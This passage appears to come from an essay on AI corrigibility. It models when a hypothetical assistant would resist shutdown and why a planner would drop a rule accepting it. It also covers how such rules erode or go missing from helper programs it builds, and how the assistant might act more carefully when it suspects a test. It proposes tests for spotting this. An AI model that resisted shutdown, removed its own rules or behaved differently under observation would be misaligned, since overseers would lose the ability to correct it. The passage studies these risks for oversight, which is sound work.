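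Suppose the company wants to stop the assistant on Wednesday, reducing the project's worth from 8 to 0. If the assistant cares only about the project, it will resist whenever it has some chance of success and nothing else to lose. If it places a penalty of 10 on resisting, even successful resistance is worth 8 − 10 = −2, so it accepts the shutdown. The same penalty would be too small for a project worth 20. A rule to accept shutdown gets in the way of almost any long-term goal, so a planner that can remove its rules would gain a lot by removing this one. An assistant that complies only out of habit may stop once it notices the habit, and one that complies to keep people's trust may stop once it no longer needs those people.

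The division is more likely to last if the assistant values people's control for its own sake and judges its future by its present values. It would then refuse to delete the rule even during a free period, when nobody was asking it to shut down. But it would also protect mistaken rules. If the company decided that it was too strict about promises, the assistant might resist correction unless accepting correction mattered more to it than promises did. An agent that doesn't mind losing its goals would be easy to correct, but might lose its acceptance of shutdown just as easily.

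Gillen said in 2024 that strong preferences about intermediate times could overcome the results that seem to show that coherent agents are incorrigible. He added that this helps only if developers have a lot of control over those preferences and the preferences are stable enough. faul_sname thought that developers' control was growing, but doubted that trained systems, people or organisations have preferences that stable.

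The modeller can look for early signs by running copies of the assistant.

| Test | Rules likely to last | Rules likely to erode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it, in a free period, to improve its own instructions | It keeps the rule about promises and drops useless rechecks | It weakens the rule or adds exceptions |
| Let it set up a helper program for the migration | It gives the helper the same rule | It leaves the rule out |
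| Offer a useful breach of promise in its last week | It keeps the promise | It breaks a promise that it would have kept earlier |
| Repeat the stakes test after training on longer tasks | It needs as large a gain as before to break a promise | It breaks promises for smaller gains |

An assistant may edit its instructions more carefully if it suspects it is being tested, so the modeller should also check any changes it makes during ordinary work. The helper program is especially informative because a rule about the assistant's own actions could pass the other three tests and still be missing from everything the assistant builds. If only the last test gives a bad result, the cause is more likely to be training than the assistant's own reflection, and the company could reward kept promises in the next round.
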